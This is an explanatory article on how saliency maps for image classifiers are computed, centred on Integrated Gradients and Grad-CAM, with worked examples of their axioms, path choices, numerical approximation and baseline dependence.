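# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM: how saliency maps are computed, and why they often explain little

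## What does a saliency map claim to show?

A saliency map is a picture, usually laid over a photograph, that marks which parts of the photograph mattered to a neural network's decision. Each part has a score, called an attribution, and bright areas have high scores. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and some researchers hope the maps will assist doctors who use a model to read medical images. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are two common ways to compute the scores. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels by comparing the image with a reference image called a baseline, while Grad-CAM scores coarse regions from the activity of a late layer in the network. Both use the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as its inputs change.

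*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) opens with a photograph of a tiger cat beside a boxer dog. The photograph is a good test case because a network can recognise both animals, so the saliency map for "tiger cat" should differ from the one for "boxer".

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives the photograph as a list of numbers, *x*. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a 224 × 224 image has 150,528. The classifier is a function that takes *x* and returns a score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

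Because of that final step, the probability of "tiger cat" can rise either because the tiger cat score goes up or because the boxer score goes down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw class scores for this reason when generating images typical of a class. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the softmax value because it reflects why the model picked one label over the others. Both choices are defensible, but a viewer can't tell from the map alone which one its maker used.

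The network turns pixels into scores through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge from dark to light. The grid of sums from one filter is called a feature map, or channel, and a layer has many of them. Later layers apply their filters to earlier feature maps, and pooling steps shrink the grids along the way, so one number deep in the network depends on a large patch of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to show which input patterns activate a given feature map.

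A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, usually follows a convolution. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The gradient of a class score has one entry for each input number. The entry for a pixel's red value is the change in the score when that value rises by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed, divided by the size of the rise. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, works from the score back to the pixels and computes all 150,528 entries in one pass, so there is no need to change the pixels one at a time. At a ReLU, it passes the gradient back only where the unit's input was positive. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*,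 the numbers 1, 0, −1 and −10 enter a ReLU layer, and gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 come back from the layer above. Only the 0.4 gets through. A different photograph would activate different units and so have a different gradient.

### The attribution problem

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients. For a function *F* that represents the network and an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), an attribution is a list (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) in which *a*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to the prediction *F*(*x*). They also include a baseline in the definition, arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

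This settles the form of the answer but leaves "contribution" undefined. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as input values and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many lists of contributions are possible. Suppose the tiger cat score is 12. One list could give all 12 to the whiskers, another could spread the 12 evenly over the photograph, and a third could give 20 to the cat and −8 to the dog. All three sum to 12, so arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one. Researchers therefore add conditions, such as completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Wang and colleagues caution that a method can meet such conditions and still not yield a useful explanation.

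### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the simplest answer to the problem before it was formally stated. They began with a classifier that is a weighted sum, *S*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but near any one photograph a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one whose weights are the gradient. So they computed the gradient of the class score, took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour entries, and displayed the result.

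Simonyan and colleagues interpret the bright pixels as those that need to change least to move the score most. They expect these pixels to lie on the object, but nothing in the Taylor expansion guarantees it. They tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which, unlike their method, had been trained on object locations. Gradients evidently carry information about where objects are. But the boxes also depended partly on a colour-segmentation step, which spread the bright spots into neighbouring areas of similar colour. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map might catch only the most distinctive part of an object.

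A first variant multiplies each gradient entry by the corresponding input value, so that *a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues arrive at the same product from linear models, where analysts ordinarily multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature.

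Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what a high score means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show this with the model *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, which predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for *x*₁ and 10 for *x*₂, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it is invested in *x*₂. But if the investor holds $100,000 of *x*₁ and $1,000 of *x*₂, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from *x*₁ and only $10,000 from *x*₂. The model is exactly linear, so approximation error doesn't explain why the ranking reverses. A plain gradient map shows sensitivity, which is how much a small change in an input would change the output, while gradient times input estimates contribution, which is how much of the output came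 from that input.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by the input prevents a pixel with the value zero from ever receiving a score. If zero stands for black, a map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball. Fully black stripes on the tiger cat would also be missing, however heavily the network relied on them. Smilkov and colleagues also doubt how far the crisper look of these maps reflects the network, because a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map.

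### From scores to a picture

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2017) describes the output of either method as an array with three dimensions: height, width and colour. To display this array with one shade per pixel, someone has to decide how to reduce each pixel's colour values to a single value.

The first step is to combine each pixel's three colour-channel scores into one. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues added the scores together. A pixel with +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue scores 3 under the maximum rule and may be among the brightest in the map, but it scores zero under the sum and disappears.

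A saliency map can also discard the sign of each value by plotting absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, yet both are evidence of a ball. This reasoning is fair for the plain gradient, whose sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. It works less well for contributions, where a minus sign is supposed to mean evidence against the class. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) defines a large negative attribution as a feature that strongly lowers the output, but still plots absolute values. If the boxer's face lowers the tiger cat score, such a map highlights the dog's face as well as the cat's stripes.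 Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) add that dropping the sign can make attributions from two very different networks look alike.

Brightness probably shapes a viewer's impression most. Attributions are very unequal, and a linear brightness scale that keeps their proportions shows almost none of them. Sundararajan and colleagues mapped a photograph of a fireboat with Integrated Gradients and found that the picture displayed roughly the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. Across their images, covering 80 per cent took around 150,000 pixels out of a million. The usual remedy is to clip the scores, lowering every score above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile. For the fireboat, the highest score was about 25 times that of the last pixel needed to cover three quarters of the attribution. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, that pixel sits near level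 10, which looks black. Clipping cut the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel to about level 50, where a person can see it, but it also removed all differences within the top 1 per cent.

Software has default settings for these decisions. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, sums the colour channels, takes absolute values and clips the highest scores that together hold 2 per cent of the total attribution. This is much milder than clipping at the 99th percentile, which would clip the top 10,000 pixels in a picture of a million. On the fireboat's figures, Captum's rule would clip about 130 at most.

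Sundararajan and colleagues had five ophthalmologists compare different displays of the same attributions for photographs of the retina. Over 87 images, the doctors preferred an unclipped map to a heavily clipped one by about two to one. They complained that the clipped map highlighted irrelevant features, though the unclipped map more often missed important ones. Over another 51 images, they preferred simple outlines to the clipped map, again by about two to one, even though the outlines missed more important features. The study did not measure whether any display improved diagnosis.

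The last step is to overlay the scores on the photograph. Some authors use the scores to dim the photograph wherever attribution is low, so a dark area stays dark whatever its score. Others lay colours over a grey copy. The heat-map tool in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* blurs the attributions by default before laying them over the image at half opacity. Blurring can turn isolated pixels into a smooth patch over the cat, in which case the smoothness comes from the drawing code.

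### Three senses of "vague"

People who call saliency maps vague may have any of three complaints in mind, and curing one can leave the others as they were.

A map may not show clearly where the important regions are. Raw gradient maps are speckled. In a map for a gazelle, Smilkov and colleagues found that the bright pixels at best roughly matched the regions a person would pick out. Grad-CAM instead produces a soft blob with no fine detail. With the cat and the dog, a raw gradient map may scatter dots over both animals, while Grad-CAM may highlight a blurry area somewhere around the cat's body.

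Even a sharp map may also leave unclear what brightness means. A bright pixel on the cat's ear could mark sensitivity or contribution, which can differ widely, as the investment example shows. A dark pixel is no easier to read, because once the output has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature the network depends on heavily. Selvaraju and colleagues mapped the cat-and-dog photograph with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU. The maps had fine detail, but the one for "tiger cat" was nearly identical to the one for "boxer", so brightness in them can hardly mean evidence for one animal over the other.

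Finally, a saliency map may not show which property of a region mattered. Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" correctly covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the coarse map does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Stripes, pointed ears and eyes all lie inside the highlighted area. When the researchers combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, the stripes stood out, and they count the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat. They may well be right, but the label "stripes" comes from the person looking, and the same pixels also carry the fur's colour and contrast and the curve of the flank.

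In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar runs into this problem with an image of a bowl of ramen, which a network correctly labelled "soup bowl" with a probability of 50 per cent. One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have used eggs together with chopsticks, or the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. "We just do not know," Molnar concludes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients: their method scores individual inputs, and they had not addressed how those inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them.

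## How does Integrated Gradients compute a pixel's score?

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that leads from the baseline to the photograph, instead of relying on the gradient at the photograph alone. In the paper that introduced the method, Sundararajan and colleagues give the reason with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one ReLU:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

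As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises with it from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however large *x* becomes. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and *x* must account for the whole rise because it is the network's only input. But the output is flat around *x* = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is gradient times input.

As the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance, 2, to get a score of 1.

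A plain gradient map can leave the cat's stripes dark for the same reason. The same pixels can have a large gradient in a much dimmer copy of the photograph, where the network's cat score may still be well below its maximum.

### The formula

For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of the *i*-th input value is

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The number α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the photograph (α = 1). If the baseline is black, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30 per cent of its brightness. The integral is the average gradient for one input value over all the images on this line, and the factor in front is how much that value changes from the baseline to the photograph. Each pixel gets three scores, one for each colour.

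Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let *g*(α) = *F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)), which is the network's output at position α. All the input values change together as α grows, so by the chain rule the slope of *g* is

*g*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the scores. The two must be equal, so

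Σᵢ IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

For a linear model with weights *w*, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the score is *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ). With a baseline of zero, this equals gradient times input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives half the correct value in a worked example because its integral contains an extra α. The halved scores violate completeness. For the investor in the previous section, whose final capital is $115,000, they would add up to only $57,500.

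In their derivation, Sundararajan and colleagues assume that *F* is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would give it a score of 0 for a rise of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stronger conditions, that the output's rate of change is limited and that the gradient exists at almost every point of the line. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition and usually the second.

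### Computing the scores in steps

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software replaces it with a sum over *m* steps:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) × Σₖ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ, for *k* = 1, …, *m*

The program generates *m* images at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to the image and runs backpropagation on each. For each pixel, it averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline. This takes *m* gradient computations, whereas a plain gradient map takes one.

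The function *F* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ shows how good the approximation is. Take the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). At position α the point is (α, 3α). The gradient for *x*₁ is the current value of *x*₂, or 3α, which averages 1.5 over the line, and *x*₁ travels a distance of 1, so its score is 1.5. The gradient for *x*₂ is α, which averages 0.5, and *x*₂ travels a distance of 3, so its score is also 1.5. The total is 3, the value of *F* at the input. The sum comes out higher:

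| Steps | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Total | Error in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.575 | 1.575 | 3.15 | 5% |
| 300 | 1.505 | 1.505 | 3.01 | 0.3% |
| Exact integral | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | – |

With a single step, the method takes the gradient only at the input itself, so it reduces to gradient times input. The totals are too high because the gradients grow along the line from the baseline to the input, and the formula uses the gradient at the end of each interval closest to the input.

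Completeness lets developers detect such errors without knowing the exact scores. They can run the network on the image and the baseline, subtract the baseline's output from the image's, and compare the difference with the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and suggest using more steps if the two values disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear.

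*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound on the error in the total that is proportional to 1/*m* for a function whose gradient changes at a limited rate, so doubling the number of steps halves this bound. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) proposes spacing the steps unevenly to minimise an estimate of the error, which is largest where the gradient changes fastest. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation page lists a default of 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre method, which chooses the sampling points and their weights so that the sum is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. For *x*₁ · *x*₂, one sample at the midpoint of the line gives the exact scores, 1.5 and 1.5.

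The completeness check tests only the sum of the scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the numerical error of the whole integral. Errors in individual scores can cancel in that sum. For example, the exact scores for *F* = *x*₁² − *x*₂² at (1, 1), again with a baseline of (0, 0), are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, and a single step gives 2 and −2, but both pairs pass the check because they add up to the correct total of 0.

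### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to judge attribution methods by experiment, for example by altering high-scoring pixels and checking whether the class score fell. They concluded that a bad result could always come from a faulty method, a faulty model, or unnatural images created by the test. So they listed properties that any reasonable method should have, called them axioms, and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them.

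Sensitivity (a) requires that if an input differs from the baseline in just one value, and the network's outputs for the two differ, that value gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom on the one-ReLU network at the start of this section. Guided Backpropagation also violates the axiom.

Sensitivity (b) covers the opposite case, requiring a score of zero for any value the function never uses. If a classifier crops the border off every photograph before doing anything else, Integrated Gradients gives the border pixels a score of zero because their gradient is zero at every step.

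Under linearity, if a developer averages the class scores of two classifiers, the attributions for the average must be the average of the classifiers' attributions. Under symmetry, interchangeable inputs with the same value and baseline must get the same attribution. For example, swapping *x*₁ and *x*₂ doesn't change a model that depends only on *x*₁ + *x*₂, so their attributions must be equal if both are 1 and both have a baseline of 0.

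Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output for every possible input, however differently an engineer has built them. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

*f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

*g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

*f* and *g* give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces each unit's gradient with the unit's change in output from the baseline divided by its change in input. It gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Gradients obey the chain rule, so a network's internal arrangement does not affect its Integrated Gradients scores. Ratios over large steps generally do not obey the chain rule.

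There is an exception where the gradient does not exist. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs of max(*x*₁, *x*₂) are equal at every point, so the function has a kink all along the line, but software still returns a value for the gradient. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂, and the software uses the usual convention that ReLU has zero gradient at zero, *x*₁ and *x*₂ get scores of 0 and 1. If the programmer writes the same function as ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *x*₁, the scores are 1 and 0.

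The remaining axiom is completeness. It doesn't imply sensitivity (a) on its own, because a method could assign the whole difference in output to the top-left pixel of every image and still be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless describe completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity (a), reasoning that if only one value has changed, that value must receive the whole difference. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) explains that the implication holds for Integrated Gradients because an input value equal to its baseline always scores zero, so the whole difference must go to the changed value.

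### Other paths

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define a path method for any smooth route γ(α) that starts at *x*′ and ends at *x*:

score of *x*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at γ(α)] × γᵢ′(α) dα

The second factor is how fast the *i*-th value is changing at that moment. On a straight line this speed is constant, and the formula becomes Integrated Gradients. The proof of completeness also works for other paths, because the fundamental theorem of calculus depends only on the two endpoints.

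The individual scores, however, depend heavily on the path. Suppose that *x*₁ moves first on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 3), and *x*₂ follows. While *x*₁ moves, *x*₂ is still 0, so the product stays at 0 and *x*₁ scores 0. The product then rises to 3 as *x*₂ moves, so *x*₂ scores 3. In the opposite order, *x*₁ scores 3 and *x*₂ scores 0. Lerma and Lucas show this on a graph with *x*₁ on the horizontal axis and *x*₂ on the vertical axis. The area under the path is the score of *x*₁, and the area above it is the score of *x*₂. The diagonal path cuts the rectangle in half, so each variable scores 1.5. Bending the path can produce any other division of the 3.

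Another option is to keep the straight line but divide the change in output differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes path-based methods as different ways of dividing each small change in output among the inputs as the point moves. Any shares that add up to one at every step produce complete attributions. Important Direction Gradient Integration makes the shares proportional to the squared gradients, which gives *x*₁ · *x*₂ at (1, 3) scores of 2.7 and 0.3. But the method is not linear. For 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ at (1, 1), it gives scores of 2.4 and 0.6, although *x*₁ contributes 2 to the sum and *x*₂ contributes 1.

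*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, once a smooth path is fixed, the path formula above is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, so the dispute is about which path to use.

### Sharing costs

Long before deep networks, economists worked on the similar problem of dividing the cost of a joint project fairly among its participants. Here *F*(*x*) is the cost of meeting the participants' demands, *x*. The Aumann–Shapley rule, named after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, scales all the demands up together from zero. At every stage, each participant pays the extra cost that their own growing demand causes. These payments are the Integrated Gradients scores for *F* with zero demand as the baseline.

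The Shapley–Shubik method, based on an older idea of Shapley's, divides the cost differently. Participants join one at a time with their full demand, and each pays the cost they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the two rules on (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1). Suppose two towns draw 5 units and 1 unit of water, and the cost is the cube of the total, or 216. Aumann–Shapley charges them 180 and 36, the same price per unit. Under Shapley–Shubik, the larger town pays 125 if it joins first and 215 if it joins second, so its share is 170 and the smaller town's is 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional Aumann–Shapley split a bit more principled.

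Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider the function *x*₁¹⁰⁰ · *x*₂ at (2, 2). Shapley–Shubik gives each input half the credit, while Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ a hundred times as much as *x*₂. For products of powers with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. Both exponents in *x*₁ · *x*₂ are 1, so it splits the credit evenly at (1, 3) even though one input is three times the other.

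For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), it is harder to say which rule is right. All along the straight line from (0, 0), *x*₁ is the smaller value, so the output equals *x*₁, and Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0. Under Shapley–Shubik, the input that moves first achieves nothing, because the other is still 0, and the one that moves second raises the output to 1. Averaging the two orders gives 1/2 each. One can defend the scores of 1 and 0 on the ground that *x*₁ alone is holding the output down, and the equal scores on the ground that neither input could have raised it without the other. Both methods satisfy all the axioms above, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but the correct scores are again 1/2 each.)

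A weakness of Integrated Gradients is that a small change in the input can change its scores sharply. In this toy function, it gives everything to *x*₁ at (1, 1.01) and everything to *x*₂ at (1, 0.99), while the Shapley–Shubik scores barely change. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that networks with ReLU or max units can have the same problem, with no limit on how fast the scores change with the input. If the network's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the scores.

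Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two rules by splitting each input's change into many tiny pieces and treating each piece as a separate participant. When thousands of pieces are added in random order, all the inputs rise at nearly the same relative pace, so the path stays close to the straight line. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₁ is then nearly always the smaller and gets nearly all the credit. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proves that Shapley values approach the Aumann–Shapley value as the pieces shrink, when the function has a continuous gradient.

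For images, the amount of computation may be reason enough to choose Integrated Gradients over Shapley–Shubik. For a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, Shapley–Shubik needs 10,000 runs of the network to add the pixels in just one order. It also feeds the network images that mix pixels from the photograph with black ones, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic than the dimmed copies of the photograph that Integrated Gradients uses.

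### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues showed that their method satisfies the axioms. They also claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later researchers found both claims too strong.

The claim about path methods rests on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that Friedman considered only costs that never fall as demand rises, and only payments that are never negative. A class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative, so his theorem does not apply. Without his restrictions, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, a path in the rectangle for *x*₁ · *x*₂ could run once anticlockwise around the edge, then continue along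 the bottom and up the right side to (1, 3). This path gives *x*₁ a score of −3 and *x*₂ a score of 6. The total is correct, but *x*₁ has a negative score even though increasing it never lowers the function in this rectangle.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. For functions with a continuous gradient, completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and the new axiom together allow only methods that use a path that never doubles back, or a weighted average of such paths. Shapley–Shubik is one of these averages, so it is still allowed. They leave open whether the original axioms allow anything other than paths and averages of paths once paths may double back.

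The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have the same value and the same baseline, so it doesn't constrain the path at (1, 3), where the values differ. Lerma and Lucas construct a method that uses the straight line when the values match and a curve when they do not. An even simpler rule moves the inputs with the largest changes first, and inputs with equal changes together. It preserves symmetry, yet at (1, 3) it moves *x*₂ first and gives the entire 3 to *x*₁. Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without some justification.

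Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, an axiom from cost sharing that requires scores not to depend on the units of measurement. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, and a pixel the same score on a scale of 0 to 255 as on one of 0 to 1, if the baseline and the model are converted too. The rule of moving the largest change first violates this axiom. If *x*₁ is measured in tenths, its value becomes 10, so it moves before *x*₂ and the scores reverse.

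The new axiom also shows why the path must be straight. Changing each pixel's units can turn any baseline into all zeros and any image that differs from it at every pixel into all ones, so the path must have the same shape in every case. On the path from all zeros to all ones, every pixel has the same starting value and the same final value, so by symmetry they must all change together. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, only Integrated Gradients meets both axioms.

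Shapley–Shubik meets them too, but it averages over many paths. To single out Integrated Gradients among all attribution methods, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need a further condition, such as proportionality. This requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs whenever the output depends only on the inputs' sum and the baseline is zero. Splitting the water bill into 180 and 36 satisfies this condition, but splitting it into 170 and 46 does not. Sundararajan and Najmi had already claimed uniqueness from proportionality, but their proof had the same flaw as the appeal to Friedman's theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the proof by adding non-decreasing positivity and completeness. They concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

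A reader who accepts these conditions still has to choose a baseline, because every theorem takes it as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of *x*₁ · *x*₂ at (1, 1), where the scores are 1/2 and 1/2 from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0).

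## Why are Integrated Gradients maps speckled, and why do they change with the baseline?

In an Integrated Gradients map, pixels with strongly positive scores often sit beside pixels with strongly negative ones, even where the photograph is nearly all one colour. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) note in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that this makes the maps hard to read. Replacing a black baseline with a white one can also change a map a great deal, even though the network and the photograph stay the same. The speckle comes mainly from the gradients that the method collects along the path from the baseline to the photograph, and the dependence on the baseline comes mainly from the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) in the formula.

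### Pixels that match the baseline

A pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline always scores zero, so black fur scores zero when the baseline is black. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show the effect on a photograph of a killer whale. The network labels the whale correctly and with high confidence, but the map leaves out the black parts of its body. With a white baseline, the map includes the black parts but leaves out the white ones.

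Their second example is a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a reading of zero, which would be fatal, and the model predicts a high risk. If the baseline is also zero, Integrated Gradients attributes none of the prediction to the reading. Zero is an extreme blood sugar level, so it is a poor choice to represent a missing reading.

A score of zero is correct if the baseline represents absence, since a map shouldn't highlight what isn't there. Cui and Fan (2026) defend the all-zero image on these grounds in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people and models both understand an image through its pixel values, so zero is the natural reference, much as a stationary road is the natural reference for a car's speed. They concede that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores when its input is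 black. The argument also assumes that zero means black. Schut and colleagues point out that developers often shift pixel values so that the training images average zero, and for such a network an all-zero input is the average colour.

### What should "missing" mean?

Each baseline rests on an assumption about what a pixel looks like when its information is absent. Sturmfels and colleagues compare four alternatives to black:

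| Baseline | What "missing" means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The pixel is black | Black parts of the object score zero |
| Maximum distance | The pixel is as different from its real value as possible | The baseline still contains the photograph's outlines |
| Blurred | Fine detail is gone but rough colours remain | Smooth areas score close to zero |
| Uniform noise | The pixel could be any colour, all equally likely | Some pixels match the baseline by chance |
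| Gaussian noise | The pixel is its real colour plus a random error | Some pixels match by chance, and weak noise hides little |

The maximum-distance baseline sets each colour value to 0 or 255, whichever is further from the original. Every value then differs from the baseline by at least half the range, so no pixel can match it. But this baseline resembles a crude negative of the photograph, so it no longer represents a lack of information.

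A blurred baseline removes information in a way that people find intuitive, but it works badly on the killer whale's flank. If a black patch is wider than the blur, blurring leaves its centre unchanged, so the centre scores zero again. Blurring changes edges and fine textures most, so they tend to stand out in the map.

Integrated Gradients maps can change with the baseline even when the network finds every baseline uninformative. Schut and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a toucan using five baselines: black, white, the average colour, noise and a blurred copy. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5 per cent on all five baselines, but the five maps looked different.

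Experiments don't settle which baseline to use, either. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class probability falls, so the tester must also choose what to replace them with. Schut and colleagues ran the test with both black and white replacement pixels, on a scale where lower is better. Maps with a black baseline scored 0.031 with black replacements and 0.080 with white ones, while maps with a white baseline scored 0.089 with black and 0.028 with white. Each baseline did better when the test used the same color to represent missing pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues also ran deletion tests and did not name a best baseline.

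### Expected gradients

A single random baseline leaves gaps wherever it happens to match the photograph. Averaging over many baselines fills them in. Expected gradients, a method that Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed, does this with the formula

EG*ᵢ*(*x*) = E[ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ]

Here E is an average over random draws. Each draw picks a baseline *x*′ from a distribution *D* and a position α uniformly between 0 and 1. The program computes one gradient per draw, multiplies it by the difference between the input and that baseline, and averages the results. Sturmfels and colleagues use 500 draws.

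*D* can be noise, but Erion and colleagues use the training images, so a missing pixel could have the value of the same pixel in any of them. The scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the average output over the baselines. With the same number of gradient computations, the total is less accurate than for ordinary Integrated Gradients, because the random samples have to cover both the path and the distribution.

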